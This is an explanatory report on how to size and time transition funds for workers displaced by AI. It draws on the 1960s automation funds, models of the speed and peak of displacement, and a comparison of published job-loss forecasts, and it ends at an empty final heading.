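# Designing transition funds for workers displaced by AI when the pace and scale of job loss are unknown

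## What a transition fund is

A transition fund is money set aside to support workers and their communities through a large loss of jobs. In the version now under discussion for artificial intelligence, a government would finance the fund from automation profits, meaning the income and share value that AI developers and firms using AI gain when machines do work that people used to do. The fund would support workers who lose jobs to AI, for instance by paying them an income while they look for work or covering the cost of a training course.

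Someone has to commit money to a transition fund before anyone knows how many workers will need it, and published forecasts of job loss differ by a factor of ten or more. If the fund is too small, it runs out partway through and the last people to lose their jobs get the least. If it is too large, it holds money that firms or taxpayers had other uses for. A fund can also pay out at the wrong time. It may spend most of its money in a mild first phase and have little left for a severe later one, or it may start paying after people have already sold their houses. West Coast dock employers and their union spent too early in the 1960s, for reasons that were hard to see at the time.

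### Displacement

Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine or AI system now does the work, whether or not the worker soon finds another. It overlaps with unemployment but is not the same. If a bank replaces 300 clerks with software and all of them find work within a week, displacement is 300 but unemployment barely changes. When a recession closes a restaurant, unemployment rises without any displacement. Across a whole economy, displacement can continue for years without a matching rise in unemployment. The standard argument, which *Technology and Employment* makes, is that labor-saving methods lower costs and prices, so people buy more, and producing the extra output requires more workers.

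Turnover is the ordinary coming and going of staff. A shop can lose a third of its workers in a year without displacing anyone if it hires new people into the same posts. Exposure measures how many of a job's tasks AI could perform. An exposed worker may keep the job for decades, perhaps at higher pay.

Whether workers can transfer to other jobs when theirs are eliminated also matters. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, gave two contrasting cases. Automatic tire presses eliminated the work of a dozen or more people per line, but the unions hardly objected because contracts in such industries generally gave workers broad rights to transfer within the plant. Airline navigators had no other jobs to transfer to, so when small computers took over their work on some overseas flights, the only real issue left to bargain over was severance pay.

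The number of displaced workers depends heavily on how they are counted. *The Ins and Outs of Displacement* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 1.6 to 1.9 million Americans in early 1983 had lost jobs in declining industries or occupations. When the office counted only those out of work for more than 26 weeks, the figure fell to about 250,000. A fund for the larger group would need to reach about seven times as many people.

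Part of that gap is the difference between a flow and a stock. The flow is the number of workers displaced in each period; the stock is the number of displaced workers still without work at a given moment. Suppose AI displaces 10,000 workers a month and each needs five months to find a new job. The stock climbs for five months and then settles at 50,000, because from then on 10,000 people leave it each month as another 10,000 arrive. Once things are steady,

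stock = flow × average time out of work.

Suppose AI displaces 10,000 workers a month and each takes five months to find a new job. About 50,000 people are then searching at any time, and a fund that pays each of them $2,000 a month spends $100 million a month. If the search takes ten months instead, the number searching doubles to 100,000 and the monthly bill to $200 million, though AI displaces workers at the same rate. In both cases 1.2 million jobs are lost over ten years, so that total alone is a poor guide to the monthly bill. Searches are likely to take longer in a bad wave of job losses, when many people with similar skills compete for the same vacancies.

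### The four decisions, and the fund's neighbors

Four decisions define a transition fund: where the money comes from, how much the fund holds, when it pays, and whom it pays. Other institutions make these decisions differently.

Unemployment insurance in the United States uses payroll taxes to pay benefits for a limited number of weeks to eligible workers who lose a job through no fault of their own, whether because of a recession or automation. It is the obvious base for a transition fund, but a weak one at present. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) notes that the share of jobless Americans who claim it has shrunk since the mid-twentieth century.

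A universal basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, with no end date. Its cost is easy to predict because it depends on the population and the size of the payment, not on how many jobs are lost to AI. But it is expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to some 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year.

A transition fund directs its money to displaced workers, and its designers would normally expect to spend it down. A sovereign wealth fund, by contrast, is a state-owned investment fund that is usually meant to last indefinitely. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes its basic function as to "hold and invest government savings" for citizens' present and future needs. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which now holds $91 billion, has saved the state's surplus oil revenue since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.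 The 2026 dividend is $1,200, and a resident who lost a job last month gets the same amount as one who is still working.

Company severance is narrower, since one employer pays only its own departing staff, usually once. Workers tend to like it. Weber's *How to Retrain the Unemployed* reports that General Electric gave employees facing permanent layoff a choice between retraining on almost full pay and a lump sum. Of the roughly 1,700 people who came under the plan by August 1961, nearly all took the lump sum.

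Three existing institutions offer working models for parts of a transition fund. Wealth funds show how a state can turn a windfall into lasting savings and keep later governments from raiding them. An endowment, such as a university's, invests money for a fixed purpose and limits each year's withdrawals by a spending rule, a formula that lets the institution pay its bills every year and still keep the capital. Endowments suit steady needs, which a wave of displacement would not create. Trade adjustment programs pay for income support, retraining and job search when workers lose their jobs to imports. They have had to decide case by case why a person's job disappeared, as an AI fund would.

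### The automation funds of about 1960

American employers and unions built small transition funds more than sixty years ago. The first to attract wide notice was created by a 1959 contract between Armour, a meatpacking company, and two unions. Armour put up $500,000 to retrain and relocate workers who lost their jobs to automation, and a joint committee with an outside chairman ran the fund. TIME (1959) reported it as a milestone.

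Armour was closing obsolete plants to cut excess capacity, and had just shut six of them and let about 5,000 people go. Automation had little to do with these job losses. Killingsworth pointed out that the new techniques had scarcely reached meatpacking production, but people had come to use "automation" loosely for anything that eliminated jobs. This did no harm in a fund run by people who knew the plants, but a public fund with a legal test of whether automation caused the job loss would have had to turn most of Armour's workers away.

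The money was hard to spend. When Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant, the company and the unions offered retraining to 431 displaced workers. Only 170 responded, and the screeners judged that 60 of them would benefit. Weber, who ran a similar program for the committee in Fort Worth, thought people drew the wrong lesson from this. The committee paid the first $60 of a course and half of the rest, up to $150 in all, which left some unemployed people with a substantial bill and no promise of a job. He also doubted the screening. The state employment service advised more than 100 people, some with 20 years at the company, to look for laboring work, though the available courses included upholstery and cake decorating.

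At $150 each, the 60 suitable candidates could have drawn at most $9,000, under 2 percent of the fund. If all 5,000 workers from the earlier closures had claimed the maximum, the bill would have been $750,000, 50 percent more than Armour had put in. So nobody could judge whether $500,000 was enough without first guessing how many people would apply. The committee, whose records run to 1970, told the company and the unions early on that "collective bargaining by itself cannot fully solve these problems."

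The dockworkers' fund was far bigger. On the Pacific Coast, the longshore union had won rules that protected jobs by limiting how fast cargo moved. Many sling loads could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds, and in a customary gang of eight, four men worked while four rested. In October 1960 the union gave up much of this and let employers bring in machinery freely. In return, the employers barred layoffs due to automation and financed a $29 million fund, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966). The fund paid for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement age, extra death and disability benefits, and guaranteed minimum weekly earnings.

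The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) settles all four decisions. The employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million already in hand. The guarantee covered hours lost to the new methods but expressly excluded hours lost to a slowdown in trade. Only fully registered men qualified. If the money ran short, all guarantees and benefits would shrink in proportion. This fixed the employers' cost in advance and left the workers to bear the risk of a bad forecast.

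They were carrying a lot of risk. The basic wage in 1960 was $2.82 an hour, and the union wanted the guarantee set at 35 hours a week. Even if the full $5 million for a year had gone to the guarantee, it would have supported about 970 men with no work at all, or roughly 6 percent of the workforce.

Vietnam War cargo kept the docks busy in the 1960s. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history that is sharply critical of the deal, $13 million was left in 1966, nearly half of everything the employers had agreed to pay. The union voted to distribute it as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time men, and the next contract dropped the 35-hour guarantee in favor of larger retirement payments. By Carlsson's figures, the employers saved about $200 million over the same period, far more than they had agreed to pay.

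Containers then arrived, and productivity rose most steeply in the late 1960s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). Work grew scarce just after the men had voted in 1966 to give up the guarantee and share out the reserve. It is hard to call that vote foolish, because five years of evidence had suggested that mechanization was manageable, and people with a claim on idle money are tempted to take it. By 1971 the union wanted to replace the fund with a full week's work or pay. The strike that followed shut the coast's ports for 134 days.

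*Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* describes the 1972 settlement, which restored a guarantee of 36 hours a week for fully registered men and gave probationary workers 18. Employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year. Part of the money was to come from a tax of $1 per long ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked near the ports. This was about as close as anyone then came to charging the new technology for the jobs it removed. A federal judge struck the tax down the day after the two sides announced that the agreement was in force. The 1973 contract limited each week's payments to one fifty-second of the year's money and, every 13 weeks, distributed any surplus to workers whose checks had been cut.

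Between 1958 and 1975 the number of registered longshoremen, clerks and foremen fell from 16,428 to 11,401. The contracts barred layoffs, so most of that decline must have come through retirement, death and a tight limit on hiring. By the usual definition the industry displaced very few people, but the loss fell on younger people who would otherwise have been hired. Nobody had negotiated for them, and they had no claim on the fund.

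Today's proposals are on another scale and differ on nearly all four decisions. Senator Bernie Sanders would move half the stock of AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, while Hertel-Fernandez would let unions run unemployment benefits alongside the states. A Financial Times commentary, summarized in Traders Union's *U.S. tech giants face calls to share AI gains with workers*, recalls the postwar automation funds and proposes a tax credit, which taxes on computing power or AI use could fund, for firms that move workers into new jobs. On public ownership, Schena cautions that income from the shares Washington already holds goes back to the government with no use fixed in advance, and no existing rule would send it to displaced workers.

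## The speed, peak and duration of job displacement

The number of people out of work equals the rate of job loss times the average length of a job search only when that rate is steady. Job losses from a new technology rarely come at a steady rate. They tend to start slowly, speed up as more firms adopt the technology, and tail off once it does most of the work it can do. The peak number of people out of work therefore depends on how job losses are spread over time.

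### The S-curve

Economists usually draw such a path as a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched letter S:

D(t) = S / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

The logistic curve D(t) = S / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))) gives the share of workers who have lost a job to the technology by year t. S is the share who will eventually lose one, t0 is the year when half of those losses have happened, k sets how tightly the losses bunch around that year, and e is the constant 2.718. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic's institute, instead uses logistic curves for AI's reach and adoption and derives job losses from them.

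Yearly job losses are the slope of the curve. They peak at t0, when they equal S·k/4. Cumulative losses take about 4.4/k years to rise from 10 percent to 90 percent of S.

Suppose AI eventually displaces 9 percent of workers (S), or about 15 million Americans, which is economist Joseph Briggs's estimate in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*. If displacement takes ten years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of that total, k is 0.44 and annual job losses peak at about 1 percent of workers, or 1.65 million people. If it takes three years, k is 1.46 and losses peak at 3.3 percent, or 5.5 million. By comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counted 7.4 million people who lost jobs to closures, slack work or abolished positions from 2023 through 2025, about 2.5 million a year.

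A second equation turns the flow into people out of work:

du/dt = flow − u/T

Here u is the share of workers left jobless by the wave, du/dt is how fast that share is changing, and T is the average time without a job, in years. People join the pool as they lose jobs and leave it at the rate 1/T. Korinek and colleagues calculate that 22 percent of unemployed Americans found a job in an average month of the 2010s, which implies a T of about four and a half months. If T is eighteen months, fewer than 6 percent find a job each month.

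| Time from 10% to 90% of job losses | Average time without a job (T) | Peak flow × T | Actual peak of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 months | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 years | 18 months | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 years | 6 months | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 3 years | 18 months | 4.9 points | 3.4 points |

If 15 million workers lose their jobs over ten years and take six months to find new ones, unemployment rises by half a point at its peak, or about 0.8 million people. If the same number lose their jobs over three years and take eighteen months to find new ones, it rises by 3.4 points, or 5.7 million people. Briggs expects the 9 percent displacement he forecasts to raise unemployment by less than a point in any one year, which is consistent with these estimates as long as the losses take ten years.

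Multiplying the peak rate of job loss by the search time T overstates peak unemployment because job losses don't stay at their peak long enough for unemployment to reach that level. When searches last eighteen months, unemployment rises slowly, and job losses are already falling before it peaks. In the three-year case with eighteen-month searches, unemployment peaks about ten months after job losses do and stays more than a percentage point above normal for nearly five years.

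Speed alone does not change the total time that people spend out of work. If fifteen million people each search for six months, they spend 7.5 million years out of work in total, whether they lose their jobs over three years or ten. If each search takes eighteen months, the total is 22.5 million years. A fund's total spending on income support therefore depends mainly on how many people lose their jobs and how long each is out of work. Speed affects how much the fund must pay at once and how long it has to collect money beforehand.

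But faster displacement probably also lengthens T. In the model Korinek and colleagues use, extra searchers add little to hiring when openings are scarce. Moving into a different kind of work is also hard. Among unemployed people who find a job, only about 10 percent of managers and professionals find it outside management, professional, sales and office work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, the median guess was that a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Eighteen months is a severe assumption by that standard.

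The two equations don't account for workers spending less after losing their jobs, which can cause further layoffs. Also, u includes people who have stopped looking for work, whom the official unemployment rate omits. In January 2026, 19.3 percent of the 7.4 million displaced workers counted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics were unemployed and another 13.1 percent had left the labor force. An agency that counted only the unemployed would miss two in five of those without work, though some of the people it missed had presumably chosen to retire.

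### Job losses bunch in recessions

Routine jobs, such as those of clerks, secretaries and machine operators, have declined as a share of American employment mainly during recessions. Briggs tracked this share over several decades and found that it held steady while the economy grew, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu had earlier used the same pattern to explain why jobs were so slow to return after recent recessions. A common explanation for the pattern is that managers put off unpleasant restructuring until a downturn forces it on them.

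Looking industry by industry, Briggs also found that a technology-driven productivity gain of 1 percent normally raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points for a while, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points if the overall jobless rate is already rising. He then took 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit especially hard, including typists, travel agents and longshoremen. 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25 percent over five years, and by nearly 60 percent among photo processors. For every point that national unemployment rose, they lost about another 4 percent, so a recession that added four points would raise the average loss from 25 percent to about 40 percent. Because Goldman picked these occupations for how badly technology had hurt them, their losses are closer to a worst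 case than to a forecast for office work in general.

A recession can raise the peak a great deal. If half of the 9 percent lose their jobs within a single recession year and take a year on average to find new ones, they add about 2.8 points to unemployment by the end of that year, on top of the recession's own effect. The smooth ten-year curve with six-month searches adds half a point at its peak for the same total job loss.

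The sample is small, and in 2020 the pandemic closed workplaces directly, so it is uncertain whether firms will delay AI layoffs until a downturn. MIT's Neil Thompson expects adoption to lag well behind AI's capabilities, because firms need to give AI access to the right information and then find it profitable. He compares AI's progress to a rising tide, which people can see coming, rather than a crashing wave, but says a fast tide would still be dangerous.

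### Slow nationally, sudden locally

A national curve can also hide how abruptly jobs disappear in one place. AT&T took nearly a century to replace its telephone operators because call routing was connected to almost everything else the company did. Automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. The change was very gradual nationally, but in any particular city most of the operators' jobs disappeared when the local exchange changed over.

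*Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, compares young women's work in cities that had automated telephone operation with cities that had not yet done so. Later cohorts of young women were as likely to have a job as before, since growth in clerical and lower-skill service work made up for the lost operator jobs. But women who were operators when their city automated were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paying occupations or not working.

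David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared US local labor markets by how heavily their industries competed with Chinese imports. The surge in imports had levelled off by about 2010, but employment in the most exposed places was still depressed in 2019. A town that loses its main employer faces much the same problem whether the cause is imports or automation, and local displacement can last many years while the national average looks fine.

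In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor economist Guy Berger (2026) expects AI to bring "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions" over years and probably decades, with the business cycle still driving total unemployment. If he is right, the national S-curve of displacement is the sum of many smaller, steeper curves with different midpoints. A fund could then have plenty of money overall and still pay far too little in the few places where displacement is fastest.

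### Temporary or lasting

We have assumed so far that everyone who loses a job eventually finds another, which makes the shock temporary: u rises, peaks and falls back to where it started. In a lasting fall in the demand for labor, the economy needs fewer workers at the wages on offer, and some displaced workers never find another job. If a third of the 9 percent never worked again, unemployment and withdrawal from the labor force would together stay 3 points higher after the wave had passed. A fund meant to be spent down can cover a temporary shock, but a lasting fall requires a permanent source of income.

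Briggs thinks the shock will be temporary. American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million, and he argues that creating jobs just 5 percent faster would absorb everyone AI displaces. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, enough for 15 million displaced workers over ten years. If the same displacement took three years, though, job creation would have to run about 17 percent faster, which is much harder to imagine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT objects that no law of economics makes job creation keep up with job destruction. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) treats the two possibilities as stages, with ordinary job turnover first and a much deeper loss of work later.

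Early data cannot settle this, partly because a logistic curve well before its midpoint is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so many different ceilings fit the same early data. For example, one wave might eventually displace 3 percent of workers and another 30 percent, with both equally steep but the larger one reaching its midpoint later. When the small wave has displaced 0.30 percent of workers, the large one has displaced 0.33 percent, a difference no labor survey could reliably detect. At the ten-year pace, the small wave reaches its midpoint five years later, with 1.5 percent of workers displaced compared with 2.7 percent for the large one, but a fund would have needed most of its money in place by then.

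Measuring how long each person stays out of work is just as slow to become useful, because in the first year of a wave of job losses, a worker who will find a job in month fourteen looks the same in the data as one who never will.

US labor data from late 2026 show little disruption, so they fit almost any account of AI's effect on jobs. Unemployment fell to 4.03 percent in November, its lowest since January 2025, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. Goldman compared 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 construction jobs building data centers, according to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Korinek and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of disruption, that AI's effects may stay small or that a far larger change may have only just begun. Their scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, with almost all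 of the divergence coming after 2027, but by 2030 unemployment is 3.9 percent in the mildest and 11.9 percent in the most extreme.

Median job-search time can rise even when displacement isn't lasting longer. The median unemployed American had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks in November, a five-year high, but Berger points out that the number of long-term unemployed had hardly changed. Short-term unemployment had fallen, so those still unemployed had, on average, been searching longer.

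### Earnings after re-employment

Workers stop counting as unemployed on the day they start a new job, but their losses often go on for years. The Goldman economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels followed more than 20,000 Americans born in the 1950s and 1960s or in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980 and compared workers who lost jobs in them with other displaced workers and with people who never lost a job. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that over the ten years after the loss, the real earnings of workers displaced from these occupations grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Because the method sorts people by occupation, some of the workers counted as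 displaced by technology must have lost their jobs for other reasons, which probably makes the measured gap too small.

These workers took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their pay cut on returning to work was more than 3 percent larger. Many moved down into more routine work because the technology that eliminated their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable. In a recession, the search took roughly another three weeks, and the risks of losing the next job and of leaving the labor force each rose by another five percentage points. A wave of displacement during a recession therefore has a higher peak and does more lasting harm to each displaced worker.

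Korinek and colleagues cite older studies in which displaced workers lost 10 to 20 percent of their pay when they found a new job, with the losses concentrated among those who changed occupation. The official survey, which covers displaced workers in general, shows that fewer are regaining their old pay. Among people who had held a full-time job for at least three years, lost it and found full-time work again, about 49 percent were earning as much as before in January 2026, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. A fund that stops paying when a worker finds a job would not cover these losses, but wage insurance would temporarily make up part of them.

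The first evidence on AI displacement looks much like the older pattern. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Mei's finding that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, while younger workers took about three weeks longer. That fits the 40-year data, in which younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as others displaced by technology.

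In those data, people who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job also had wage growth about 2 percentage points higher over ten years and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of that difference may reflect who signs up rather than the effect of the course.

Young people face a different problem, reduced hiring, which mostly doesn't show up in data on job loss. Researchers at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work, mainly because firms were hiring fewer of them. Goldman's 25 occupations shrank mostly because people left or lost jobs, so lower hiring may be only the first stage of displacement. Young people whom no firm hires would have no claim on a fund for displaced workers, as happened on the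 Pacific docks.

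## What the competing forecasts say

Forecasters of AI's effect on American jobs estimate different things, including the number of displaced workers, the number of people who will have to change occupation, the unemployment rate, and the share of adults in the labor force. Some predict only the size of the economy. Designers of a transition fund need estimates of the speed, peak and duration of displacement. Goldman Sachs comes closest to giving all three. Most of the others give a number for one date, often 2030, without estimating the path before or after it.

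### One model, three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues published the most explicit forecast. They divide the economy's work into tasks that people perform repeatedly, such as reviewing a contract. The share of work that involves AI is its reach (the share of paid work it can help with or take over) multiplied by its adoption (the share of that work people actually do with AI). They estimate that reach was 14 percent and adoption 10 percent in mid-2026, so AI had a part in about 1.4 percent of paid work.

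Sometimes AI helps a worker, and sometimes it does the task alone. Automation also creates some new tasks for people, such as checking what the AI did. The net loss of human work is therefore roughly

work lost to machines = reach × adoption × automated share × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

| Assumptions and results for 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
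| Adoption | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Automated share of AI use | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Work lost to machines | – | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

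Each factor in that formula is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the product is 27 times as large. I think this explains a good deal of the spread in published forecasts, because moderate disagreements about each factor multiply into a large disagreement about the result.

Korinek and colleagues split occupations into two groups. AI affects only the cognitive group (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employs 62 percent of workers. The other group, which ranges from electricians to home health aides, gains because a richer economy increases demand for its work. As jobs shift from the first group to the second, workers have to move too.

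Employers in the model first shrink their workforce by not replacing people who quit, and lay workers off only if that isn't enough. Pay for cognitive work also falls, but slowly. Each year it closes half of the remaining gap to the level at which everyone would have a job.

Workers are also slow to move between groups. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job change groups. From this, Korinek and colleagues calculate that searching for a job outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. They lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that changing groups must be harder when much of a group is searching at once for jobs that other employers have not yet created.

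With today's labor force of 170.7 million, the modest scenario implies about 0.2 million more unemployed people by 2030, the substantial scenario 1.4 million more, and the extreme scenario 14 million more.

In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent over three and a half years. About 7.5 percent of cognitive workers quit every year, so employers could make the whole reduction without layoffs by leaving posts empty. A fund that paid only laid-off workers might then pay almost nobody, even though 1.4 million more people would be out of work.

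The unemployment rate can also be a poor measure of harm. In the extreme scenario, if pay for cognitive work adjusted immediately, unemployment would be only 3.1 percent, but cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. If their pay hardly changed, unemployment would reach 15.2 percent. Economists don't agree on how fast pay adjusts.

The 11.9 percent figure is not a peak. The scenarios stop in January 2030, largely because Korinek and colleagues leave out robots. At that point in the extreme scenario, their curves show AI taking on about another 13 percent of the economy's work each year, close to its fastest pace. They also leave out recessions and any fall in spending. A displaced worker who moves to a new group in the model immediately earns that group's pay, with no penalty for lost experience. Most of these omissions make the scenarios milder than what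 the same assumptions would produce in practice.

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, some outside economists who read a draft questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others felt that the modest scenario understates what the data already show.

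Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They ran responses from their survey of American adults through the model, and the median result was 4.6 percent unemployment in 2030, with the middle half of respondents between about 4 and 6 percent. About one respondent in ten held views in line with the extreme scenario. These results reflect public opinion and are a poor substitute for probabilities.

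### Economists' odds

The best source of probabilities is the survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between October 2025 and February 2026, questioning 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the public. The institute gives the details in a summary with the same title as the paper.

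The economists gave a 47 percent chance that a "moderate" description of AI would best fit 2030 and a 14 percent chance that a "rapid" one would. In the rapid case, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. The economists' combined odds for the two cases were 61 percent, and the other groups' ranged from 55 to 62 percent.

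In the rapid case, the median economist expected labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. AI would account for roughly half of the decline to 2050, or about 10 million jobs, and an aging population presumably for most of the rest. Nearly half of the decline comes in the first five years and participation does not recover by 2050, so in the terms used earlier, this is a lasting loss of work with a fast start.

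The economists thought there was an 80 percent chance that labor force participation in 2050 would be between 45.5 and 61 percent. With today's adult population, the difference between those two figures is about 43 million people.

The economists considered more capable AI than Korinek and colleagues did, including robots, yet forecast unemployment of only 6 percent and growth of around 4 percent a year. The extreme scenario, which has no robots, gives unemployment of 11.9 percent and growth of 15 percent. Karger and colleagues found the same split within their sample. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so a run of impressive new models would not resolve their disagreement.

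### Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

Goldman has raised its estimate of the share of workers AI will displace. In August 2025 its economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong put it at 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. By June 2026 Briggs put it at 9 percent. Lichtenberg notes that Briggs first described these workers as people who would be "reallocated to new positions" and in October called them displaced. Goldman assumed throughout that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent, so the increase must come from how it converts productivity into lost jobs.

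The October conversion applies the effects of past technologies to AI. According to 赵, past technologies that raised productivity by 1 percent also raised the cumulative rate of job loss by 0.5 to 0.6 points and cut the hiring rate by about 0.2 points. Using the 0.6 figure, a 15 percent productivity gain would displace 9 percent of workers, and slower hiring would reduce employment by a further 3 percent. If AI raised productivity by only 7.5 percent, both figures would halve.

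Each 1 percent gain in productivity raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the effect fades after about two years, so the size of the rise depends on how quickly the gains arrive. If the full 15 percent gain arrived at once, the same arithmetic would add 4.5 to 6 points, though this extrapolates far beyond the small changes on which the estimates are based. If the gain were spread over ten years, each year's 1.5 percent would add about half a point and then fade. Briggs and Dong used roughly this method to reach their peak of 0.6 points, or 1 million people, as reported by Fortune (2026). Briggs warns that the effects would be much larger if adoption came early in the decade, according to Goldman Sachs's website. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, guesses that unemployment in ten years will be close to this summer's 4.1 percent.

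The McKinsey Global Institute projects that 6 to 16 million American workers may need to switch occupations by 2035, or about 7 percent of employees at the midpoint, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Some of them will move straight from one job to the next, so the projection does not give a figure for peak unemployment without guessing how long the moves take.

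### The lowest and highest forecasts

Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate is near the bottom of the range. He adds up the cost savings on each task that AI improves, weighting each task by its share of the economy. Korinek and colleagues say their modest scenario, with GDP 1.6 percent higher by 2030, is only slightly above his result.

But Acemoglu is forecasting output, and a small gain in output doesn't guarantee few lost jobs. He and Pascual Restrepo coined the term "so-so" for technologies that replace workers while saving little money. Korinek and colleagues modeled a version of this. They kept the substantial scenario's reach, adoption and productivity gains, but made AI as disruptive to workers as in the extreme scenario and made new capital scarce. GDP still rose by 7.2 percent, but total labor income fell, and fully replacing cognitive workers' lost income would have taken 84 percent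 of the GDP gain. For a fund financed by automation profits, this may be worse than the extreme scenario, where the gain is almost three times what cognitive workers lose.

The best-known high forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. His emphasis has varied since then, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that when AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a basic income.

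The earliest date in his range has passed, and unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. For it to reach even 10 percent by the latest date, May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10 million in three and a half years. That is a smaller rise than in the extreme scenario by January 2030. The forecast looks much less likely than it did, but it could still come true.

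### The forecasts side by side

The speeds below are rough conversions into jobs per year, based on today's employment. The peaks are increases above normal unemployment, except where the table gives a rate.

| Forecast | Method | Speed | Peak | Duration | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2025 | Adds up cost savings by task | Not given | Not given | Not given | Jobs; it forecasts output |
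| Korinek and colleagues, modest, September 2026 | Economic model | 0.15 million cognitive jobs a year | 0.1 points by 2030 | Stops in January 2030 | Recessions, weaker spending, robots |
| Same, substantial | Same | 1.1 million a year | 0.8 points by 2030 | Same | Same |
| Same, extreme | Same | 6 million a year | 8.1 points by 2030, probably still rising | Same | Same |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025–26 | Past links between productivity and job loss | 1.5 million a year for ten years | 0.6 points | Each shock fades in about two years | Any break with past patterns |
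| McKinsey, 2026 | Projected occupation changes | 0.7 to 1.8 million a year to 2035 | Not given | Not given | Time out of work |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid case, 2025–26 | Survey of economists | 0.4 million a year to 2050, probably faster before 2030 | 6% unemployment, plus people leaving the labor force | Lasting, to 2050 at least | The path between 2030 and 2050 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Personal judgment | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | 10 to 20% unemployment | Not given; "enduring" by June 2026 | Any published model |

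Forecasts in the middle of the range are closer together than the headlines suggest. Goldman, McKinsey and the substantial scenario all imply about 1 to 2 million lost jobs a year, on top of the usual 2.5 million or so. Job loss in the extreme scenario is four times as fast as in Goldman's forecast, and the rise in unemployment is more than thirteen times as large, because displaced workers also take far longer to find work.

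### The labor market in late 2026

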